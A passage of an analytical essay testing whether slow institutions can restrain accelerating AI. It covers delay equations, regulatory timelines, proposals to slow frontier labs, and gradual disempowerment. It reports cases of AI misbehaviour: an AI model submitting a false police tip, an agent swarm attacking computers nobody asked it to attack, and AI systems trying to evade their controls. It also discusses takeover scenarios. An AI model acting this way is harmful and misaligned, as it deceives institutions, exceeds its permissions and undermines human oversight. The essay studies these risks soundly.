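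Pachocki thinks a large change could still come from AI doing research on pretraining. Once OpenAI's models reached a certain loss, they began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics one after another, and he says an "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, because people in the field have often missed simple insights for years. If so, AI could find many of these insights quickly, but they would eventually run out, so the faster progress might be temporary.

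Google DeepMind's experience is the main evidence against a general acceleration. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

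A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helps lead the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, a much weaker condition than self-sustaining acceleration. The two statements may be compatible, especially if AI's contribution grew during the autumn. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, but the situation may have changed since.

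AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially at Anthropic, and less clearly elsewhere. The feedback loop seems more likely than not to be too weak to sustain itself, but it is getting stronger. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. A year later, METR couldn't rule out a threefold speed-up at one company, though on a different measure. Anyone relying on Brand's fourth premise should want much better data, such as how much each company spends on AI for its own research and how much a better model speeds up a whole project.

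### Accelerating AI and a collapsing society

The equations for AI progress describe how quickly algorithms improve. They don't model society, so they don't predict collapse in Tainter's sense. A technology could accelerate for years while courts, hospitals and food supplies kept working, particularly if its abilities stayed narrow or people adopted it slowly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, defined as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR still agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

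Slowing down could do damage too. Investors have lent large sums to AI companies because they expect rapid progress, so if the loop slowed early, it might cause defaults and a recession. This is a milder version of the problem in the city model, where people come to depend on growth that can't continue.

Acceleration would cause a collapse only if AI gained abilities that could do serious damage outside the laboratory, someone used them harmfully or lost control of them, and the damage spread faster than people could contain it. Acceleration makes each of these more dangerous by leaving less time between the first warning and the next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research may speed up more than the human and institutional responses to it. It also notes that AI could help with those responses, for example by improving forecasts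 or checking other AI systems' work.

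## Correction that arrives too late

A correction based on old information can overshoot. In an unfamiliar shower, the water is cold, so you turn the tap towards hot. Nothing changes for several seconds, so you turn it further, and then the water scalds you. Each turn was right for the water you could feel, but that water had left the tap several seconds earlier. A legislature dealing with a fast technology has a harder task, because the problem keeps growing while information about it reaches the legislature.

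Brand relies on slow institutions to supply negative feedback, but he doesn't say how quickly the feedback must act. A short equation gives the required speed for the simplest case.

### How old the information can be

Let x be how far a problem is above the level people will accept. Left alone, it grows at rate a. People push it back with strength k, but they act on information of age d:

dx/dt = ax - kx(t - d)

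Here x(t - d) is the size of the problem a time d ago. With current information, the problem would shrink whenever k was larger than a. With old information, k must still be larger than a, because old figures understate a growing problem and so weaken the response.

To find the longest delay that works, look for the borderline case in which the problem swings up and down forever and the swings neither grow nor die away. Put x = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the speed of the swings. The two sides match only if

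a = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd)

Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(k² - a²), and the first of them gives ωd = arccos(a/k). The delay must therefore be shorter than

arccos(a/k) / √(k² - a²)

With θ = arccos(a/k), this limit is θ/(a tan θ). Since tan θ is larger than θ for any angle between zero and a right angle, the limit is always below 1/a, the time the problem would take to grow about 2.7-fold if nobody responded. If the delay is longer than 1/a, this kind of correction fails at any strength.

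Suppose, as an illustration and not as a forecast, that a problem doubled every 3.6 months, the doubling time METR found for AI time horizons. Then 1/a would be 5.2 months, and the limits would be:

| Strength of correction (k) | Longest delay that works |
|---|---|
| 1.1a | 4.9 months |
| 1.5a | 3.9 months |
| 2a | 3.1 months |
| 5a | 1.5 months |
| 10a | 0.8 months |

So a stronger response needs fresher information. If k = 2a and the problem first appears in month zero, then with a two-month delay it peaks at about 1.5 times its starting size and settles in shrinking swings. With a six-month delay, it peaks at 3.6 times its starting size in month nine and falls to zero in month 15. But people are then still acting on figures from month nine, so they keep pushing it down. By month 24, x is about -19, an overcorrection five times as large as the problem's peak.

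A weak response doesn't solve this. At a delay of 1.5/a, the problem grows without pause if k is less than about 1.1a, and swings more and more widely if k is larger.

An important weakness of the equation is that it treats overcorrection as self-reinforcing, just as the problem was. That may be true of a market panic, but it isn't true of a disease. If people can eliminate a problem for good, the process ends when x reaches zero, and the six-month delay above was a success. The delay then matters because it raises the peak. With the same strength of correction, the problem grows to 3.6 times its starting size with a six-month delay and to more than 300 times with a twelve-month delay.

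### Ways around the limit

Slower growth helps, though less than one might expect. Halving the growth rate a in the example doubles 1/a to 10.4 months. But if people push as hard as before, k is four times the new a, and the longest workable delay rises only from 3.1 months to 3.5. If they also halve their response, the longest workable delay is 6.3 months, twice the original. Slower growth helps here mainly by allowing a gentler response to succeed.

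People can also shorten the delay, which is the time it takes to notice a problem, report it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes three figures meant to help outsiders notice problems sooner: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting of similar figures, including how often AI systems try to get around their controls.

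Asking people to review things faster weakens the correction, even if it shortens the delay. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies, describes human reviewers who tire under a fast flow of AI output and end up approving whatever they see.

Officials can also act on a forecast. If the figures are six months old and the problem doubles every 3.6 months, they can multiply the old figure by 3.2 and respond to the result. This cancels the delay if they have the growth rate right. If they think the doubling time is five months, they will multiply by only 2.3. With figures a year old, the same mistake will lead them to multiply by 5.3 instead of 10. So forecasting works best when the delay is already fairly short.

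Standing limits avoid the problem of deciding in time because they are set in advance. Examples include stock exchanges' trading pauses and the permit California requires for driverless cars. But a limit can go out of date. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires AI developers to disclose their safety procedures, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

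### When speed alone causes the failure

In the budworm forest, the trees grew until the low state of the insect population disappeared, which would have happened however slowly they grew. *Tipping points in open systems* (2012), a paper on the climate by the mathematician Peter Ashwin and colleagues, describes a different kind of failure called rate-induced tipping. In this kind, a system can keep up with a slow change in its conditions but fails under a fast change of the same size, even though it has a safe state at every stage of the change.

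A simplified version of one of their examples shows how:

dy/dt = y² - 1 + r

Here y is the system's position relative to its changing conditions, and r is the speed at which the conditions change. When the conditions stay still, r is zero, and the system returns to y = -1 from any y below 1 but runs away if y rises above 1.

Suppose the conditions change by 6 units in total. At a speed of 0.75, this takes 8 units of time. The system drifts to about y = -0.5, stays there, and returns to -1 when the change is over. At a speed of 1.25, which is above the critical speed of 1, the change takes only 4.8 units of time, but dy/dt is positive everywhere, so the system has no equilibrium. It passes y = 1 after about 4.4 units of time and keeps rising even after the conditions stop changing.

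The speed of change is a serious difficulty for arguments from history. Britain kept up with the slow Industrial Revolution that Crafts describes, but it might not have kept up with the same change in a tenth of the time. When an industry fades over 30 years, many of its workers retire and their children choose other jobs, so the region can retrain those who remain. Chan and colleagues warn that faster AI progress could displace workers before they can retrain.

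Not every system has a critical speed. If the pull back towards safety kept getting stronger as the system fell behind, faster change would only make it lag further. In the example, the pull is strongest at y = 0 and then weakens. Whether a society has a critical speed depends on whether its institutions respond more strongly under strain or start to fail. A court with twice as many cases may hire more judges, or it may build up a backlog that makes every case slower. Nobody has measured a critical speed for a whole society, so rate-induced tipping is better treated as a reason to doubt the historical record than as a prediction.

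### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Limits prepared in advance would solve much of this if people knew what to limit. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why they usually don't. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

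In the equation, waiting for evidence lengthens d, and k shrinks in the meantime. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can easily reverse, and to watch for signs that those choices need reversing.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed to serious harm. They also find that models change from month to month while laws take years.

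That mismatch is called the pacing problem, a modern idea related to Ogburn's cultural lag. The American law professor Gary Marchant and his co-editors named it in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant saw two causes. Legislators tend to write laws as if existing technology would not change, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower.

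Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recalls in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell what form the danger would take. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, which would at least let people see what was coming.

By June Amodei thought the risks had arrived. He proposed treating powerful models like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block their release. He accepted that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He may have been right both times, but although he was well informed, his view of what law would be proportionate changed in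 less time than a legislature needs to pass one.

An obvious objection to Marchant is that statutes are only part of the law. Courts also apply old principles and general duties to inventions nobody had imagined when those rules arose. In 1910 Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Under the usual rule, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, in this case a dealer. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway, without any new statute, relying partly on an 1852 case about a mislabelled poison.

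The ruling came six years after the accident and about 20 years after Americans began buying cars, so courts aren't fast either. But liability gives companies a reason to be careful before anything happens, because they expect to pay for the harm they do. And like a standing limit, a duty to take reasonable care covers new kinds of products without needing an update.

Liability works less well for the worst harms. A company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to avoid one a hundred times worse. Courts can also adapt in the wrong direction, as they did when they gave factory owners new defences against injured workers. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, a proposal that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with strong approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier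 Essay*. Combining the two seems right because they have different weaknesses.

### How long responses have taken

The European Union's AI Act is a well-documented case of a legislature trying to keep up with technology. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it took effect in August 2024. Its first bans, on practices such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

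The 2021 proposal had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. This is a point in their favour, because having a bill already under way let them respond without starting again, but the response still took 32 months.

Regulators with general powers have moved faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy rules that had applied since 2018 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

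Noticing a problem can take months too. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police's system marked it as spam. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

| Response | Delay |
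|---|---|
| Detecting and reporting the false police tip | 2 months |
| ChatGPT's release to Italy's order | 4 months |
| ChatGPT's release to EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months |
| Proposal of the EU AI Act to its first bans | 45 months |
| Scientists' warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

In the illustration, a problem doubles every 3.6 months and correction is twice as strong as growth, which puts the limit on delay at 3.1 months. Only the first of these delays is below that limit, and it covers only the time before anyone could begin to respond. The comparison is unfair to legislators in that few of the problems they deal with double that quickly. Most of the harm AI does probably grows with its use, which has risen much more slowly than its abilities. The comparison applies best to harms that depend directly on what the newest models can do, such as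 hacking.

The longest delays in these examples are for rules that a legislature or a treaty conference had to create. The Italian regulator already had the power it needed and only had to decide to use it, so the examples don't show that institutions always take years.

### A century of progress in a decade

Fast AI progress could also speed up other technologies, each needing its own rules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would happen if the next hundred years of progress took only ten. They start by imagining the last century compressed into a decade. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

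Even if invention sped up, people would still think, negotiate and vote at their usual speed, a mismatch MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. At ten times the usual pace of invention, the 13 years between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol would have brought 130 years' worth of new technology. The 45 months before the EU AI Act's first bans would have brought nearly 38 years' worth.

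Their forecast assumes that AI will become about as good as human researchers at most intellectual work, and that its total research effort will then keep growing far faster than the human workforce can. They estimate that AI's effective research labour was already growing more than twentyfold a year, and argue that half that pace would be enough, so the forecast doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop. It also assumes that the research effort will turn into working technology even though ideas get harder to find, and that institutions won't speed up to match.

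They also consider the reply that a superintelligent AI could handle the resulting problems if people had built it to share their aims. They answer that some challenges would arrive before such an AI existed, some opportunities to act would close early, and the first decisions would set precedents. For example, better advice would do little for a country that had lost a war to a new weapon a year earlier.

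The premise about turning research into technology is the doubtful one. Much of the last century's progress consisted of building and testing things, which researchers can't speed up by thinking faster. Amodei notes that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. If that doesn't change, a drug that enters it in the first year of the fast decade will reach patients near the decade's end. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI in general. Computing power for experiments might be another bottleneck, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated whether AI companies could replace scarce computing power with more research labour. One version of their model implied that the companies could, and another implied that they couldn't.

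This objection partly helps Brand's case, because if slow trials and slow construction hold back new technologies, they also give institutions more time to deal with them. But those limits don't apply to fields that people can pursue entirely on computers, including hacking and the design of AI itself. A century's progress within ten years seems unlikely in the near future across all fields, but much less far-fetched in a few of these.

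Slow institutions also delay things people want. Amodei would like drug regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments, because he worries more that they will delay cures than that they will miss dangers. He therefore wants institutions to slow AI down and speed medicine up. This position is consistent, but it is much more complicated than Brand's general confidence in slowness.

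The premise about institutions isn't certain either. Chan and colleagues point out that fast progress could push politicians into reforms. It could also push them into hasty responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. These responses would be the political form of the overcorrection in the equation.

### Proposals to slow frontier AI

If institutions can't respond more quickly, AI companies could slow down. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the time. The models were too simple to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

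By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted at least the option to slow AI development. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development, on the condition that well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives.

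In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for going further. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

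His plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, they try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments.

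In the delay equation, embedded evaluators shorten d and a slowdown reduces a. The two measures complement each other, since nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit, the most novel of these, would bar a company for a fixed period from using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day period, which it may lengthen.

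Such a wait works differently from a pause, because its effect depends on how fast the loop is already running. Suppose the rest of the work on each new model takes 60 days:

| Waiting period | Days between models | Most models in a year, however fast the work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 74 | 26 |
| 60 days | 120 | 6 |
| 90 days | 150 | 4 |

At that speed, a 14-day rule would slow the sequence by about a fifth. If AI later did the 60 days' work in five days, the same rule would hold the company back far more, and a 90-day rule would still allow at most four generations a year. So the rule becomes more restrictive as the loop speeds up, without any new decision. This is close to what Brand's fourth premise requires.

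These figures are upper limits on the effect. The company can keep using its previous model during the wait, and it can make each new model a larger improvement on the last. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work and what counts as research into new capabilities.

The same blog post raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's other measure. The company postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Still, its October stock-market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, so the delay was probably real. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions, but Mowshowitz thinks AI companies haven't given evaluators everything they were promised,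 because the companies also want to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a limit that depends on safety instead of a fixed wait. As Kaplan describes it, companies would each adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This has an advantage over a fixed wait, because a company that learned nothing in 90 days would have to keep waiting. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, so a company could stay below the limit and still build a much more capable system. Kaplan therefore thinks the limits should use other measures alongside loss.

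Some critics think this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would have no expiry date, so it would avoid the delay entirely, but somebody would have to define "too powerful" before seeing the system. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

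Others doubt that a slowdown will happen at all. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gave it "zero chance" in June. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's leader dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic had not visibly slowed by the autumn either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that METR found the company improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the weeks in which Amodei made his appeal.

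### What people would do with the time

A successful slowdown can still be wasted. If k is zero in the delay equation, halving the growth rate only postpones the result, so a problem that would have grown a thousandfold in three years does so in six.

Amodei accepts this, and says that people must use the time wisely. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. In that time the company moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Engineers can do a lot in six weeks if they already work at the company and know what to look for.

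A year or two is much less useful for making laws. It is less than half the time between the EU's first proposal and its duties for general-purpose models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and gives this as a reason for companies to set standards among themselves in parallel. So a slowdown of that length would mainly benefit researchers, evaluators and regulators who already have their powers, unless legislators began early.

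In the SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim agrees with Amodei about the danger but would put most of the effort into verification. He argues that companies can reveal more of their work to independent checkers and still compete, whereas slowing down requires them to do less of that work, which gives each a reason to cheat. His precedent is SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Neither side would take the other's word, and the Soviet Union would not allow inspectors on its soil, so each side monitored the other by satellite.

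The example supports building institutions early even more strongly than Kazim's column suggests. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since 1960, for its own military reasons, so the means of checking the treaty was twelve years old when the two countries signed it. If they had needed to invent the satellites first, a pause in the arms race might have ended before anyone could verify it. In their July statement, the employees ask for the tools before anyone has decided to use them, which seems sensible for the same reason.

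Pachocki's limits come closest to making a slowdown last until the necessary safeguards exist, but he proposes that each company adopt the limits for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this is the wrong arrangement. He welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei gave the warning. A company in that position may be sincere and still have strong reasons to conclude that it has done enough.

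## Whether governments and culture keep their power over AI

Any plan to slow AI needs somebody with the power to enforce it. A law has power only when most people obey it willingly and officials are able and willing to enforce it against the rest. Brand takes that power for granted in his slogan that "slow has all the power", but a law doesn't gain it just by being old. AI could weaken laws without changing them, by changing who obeys and enforces them.

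### Where slow institutions get their power

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power while President Gorbachev was on holiday. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But the coup failed within three days because too few people would use force for them. Officers of the special forces, for example, refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

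The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found a similar pattern in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides.

Governments also need money. English kings had to keep summoning Parliament because they couldn't pay for wars without the taxes it approved, and its members demanded concessions in return. Workers have power over factory owners because they can strike. Courts have no soldiers and little money, so they depend on people's habit of obeying them.

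Governments have more direct power over AI companies. A large data centre can't move and may use as much electricity as a city, so officials can refuse it a building permit or a connection to the grid. This power is the best reason to think Brand is right for now. In 2026 any major government could shut down the data centres on its own territory if its leaders ordered it and its officials complied.

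### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without any AI rebelling, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
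3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence in one leads to losses in the others.
6. Enough of these losses together would leave people unable to command resources or shape events, possibly for good.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Such governments can ignore their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the work of officials and soldiers, any government would be in the same position. The AI would then carry out an order to storm a parliament unless somebody had built it to refuse.

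The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found little sign that oil was the cause. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. This suggests that well-established institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, roughly as Brand would expect. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials.

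Pensioners are another difficult case for the second step, because rich countries spend heavily on them although most neither work nor fight. Pensioners do vote, and they have support from the workers who pay for pensions and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, pensioners would have only their votes to protect that spending.

Cultures, too, have depended on human work. A religion or ideology that left its followers unable to feed themselves would lose out to others, so ideas that spread widely have mostly been compatible with productive lives. Once AI produces what people need, that limit disappears. AI would also write much of what people read and provide some of their company, so it would help shape what they want.

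The fifth step describes positive feedback. Suppose each 1% loss of economic influence reduces people's political influence by 0.5%, and vice versa. An initial 10% loss of economic influence then grows to about 13%, because 10/(1 - 0.5 × 0.5) = 13.3. If both figures were 0.9%, it would grow to about 53%. A gain in human influence would grow in the same way, so the feedback doesn't favour AI by itself. The argument depends on an initial loss of human influence, which comes from AI replacing human work.

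If all six steps hold, the slow layers stop acting as a brake because they change from within. Parliament still meets and the statutes still apply, but AI systems draft the laws, advise the ministers and decide most court cases. The change has no clear date and may be hard to notice, just as the budworm forest showed few signs of trouble when its restraint on the insects disappeared. Such a society could still feed everyone and settle every dispute, so it would count as having absorbed AI, and Brand's claim could come true even though most of his readers would hate the result.

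*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Brand expects slow institutions to interrupt that progress, so he could reject the third step. But the argument requires only continued progress, not acceleration, so slowing AI down would only postpone the loss of influence.

### Property, law and loyal machines

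Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could help small groups seize power, responds in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that wages may disappear but doesn't think people would lose control of the economy. All income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He does expect wealth to become very concentrated. The richest tenth of American households already own about 90% of the shares that households hold.

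Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that property is safe only while the state protects it. Someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work, but if there were no human jobs, they would have nothing to fall back on. Everyone would then rely on the protection of a state that no longer depended on them.

Legal ownership is also different from control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. The monarchy's history supports both sides of the debate. English kings lost most of their power in open conflict, including a civil war and the execution of Charles I, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. But later monarchs gave up most of what was left without a fight, and the ceremonies continued throughout.

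Another possible safeguard is the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners. It answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". People would keep these powers in law, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal powers remain effective once nobody needs the people who hold them.

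Davidson puts more trust in AI that tells the truth and serves its users' interests. Voters and leaders with such advisers would see a loss of control coming. But an AI that faithfully serves a tax agency might resist a minister who wanted to shrink the agency, and an AI that obeys the president personally would carry out the kind of illegal order that human officials sometimes refuse. Making AI obedient could therefore strengthen the public or remove one of its protections, depending on whom developers and governments chose to make it obey.

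Davidson also asks how the people at the top could lose power. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and that so small a group could surely agree to stop competing before they all lost everything. He guesses that if developers solve technical alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But even a small group can fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperation, and some members might accept an arrangement that kept them rich for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

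He also presents the strongest version of the opposing case. In this scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. People who hand over more decisions get ahead of their neighbours, so they come to believe that handing over decisions is good. Careful people keep some control, but of a shrinking share of the economy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a little evidence on the first part of this scenario. Of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. But users gave higher ratings to conversations where that risk was greater, so a company that tried to maximise its ratings would produce more of them.

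Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that a gradual loss of human power would be bad. He compared such a loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that people could likewise lose relative power but keep their property and comfort. The aristocracy's decline was mostly peaceful in Britain, but French and Russian aristocrats fared much worse. Aristocrats who lost their privileges could also still vote, take jobs and marry into the class that replaced them.

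Davidson seems right that power would become concentrated among a few people long before everyone lost it. That does little to defend Brand's argument, because slow institutions restrain a technology on the public's behalf only while the public has some influence over them. Davidson is also right that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but people would be losing the ability to respond during that time, so acting early would help much more than acting late.

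*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI isn't disempowerment in itself, and that the loss of power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. This suggests checking whether any court, army or tax office that adopts AI could still run without it. Technicians were able to work by hand after the CrowdStrike failure, but an agency that had dismissed everyone able to do its work by hand would probably fail this check, whatever its legal powers.

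### When rivals punish restraint

Competition could weaken institutions even if their leaders saw the danger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who keeps people in charge for longer than their rivals will be slower or more expensive, and will eventually lose out. Suppose nine tenths of an industry keeps strict human control over its AI and grows by 50% a year, while the rest drops that control and doubles each year. Even if none of the careful firms changes its policy, their share of the industry falls to 68% after five years and 34% after ten.

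*Who's in Charge?* describes an early form of this, in which people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a case of a government penalizing a company for restraint. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C.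 Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before he called it a danger (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Under the law behind this second designation, training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating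 it.

The government clearly had power over an AI company here, but the Pentagon used it to push for fewer limits. Brand's slogan leaves out the possibility that a slow institution can be strong and still speed up the technology. Anthropic survived the penalty, though. It kept both its limits and later went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). So competition doesn't always ruin a company that restrains itself, at least if its products are good enough.

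A law that binds every firm in a country removes the advantage of being careless. Davidson thinks this makes the problem manageable, since governments can regulate companies and few states lead in AI. But there is no such law between countries. Trump has argued that regulation would give ground to China. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has warned that if all the leading companies are American or Chinese, Europe may have the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate. Both remarks appear in Michael Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), which summarizes New York Times interviews with more than 20 lawmakers and experts. It reports that many countries are waiting for the United States and China to move first.

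### Data centres and the backlash

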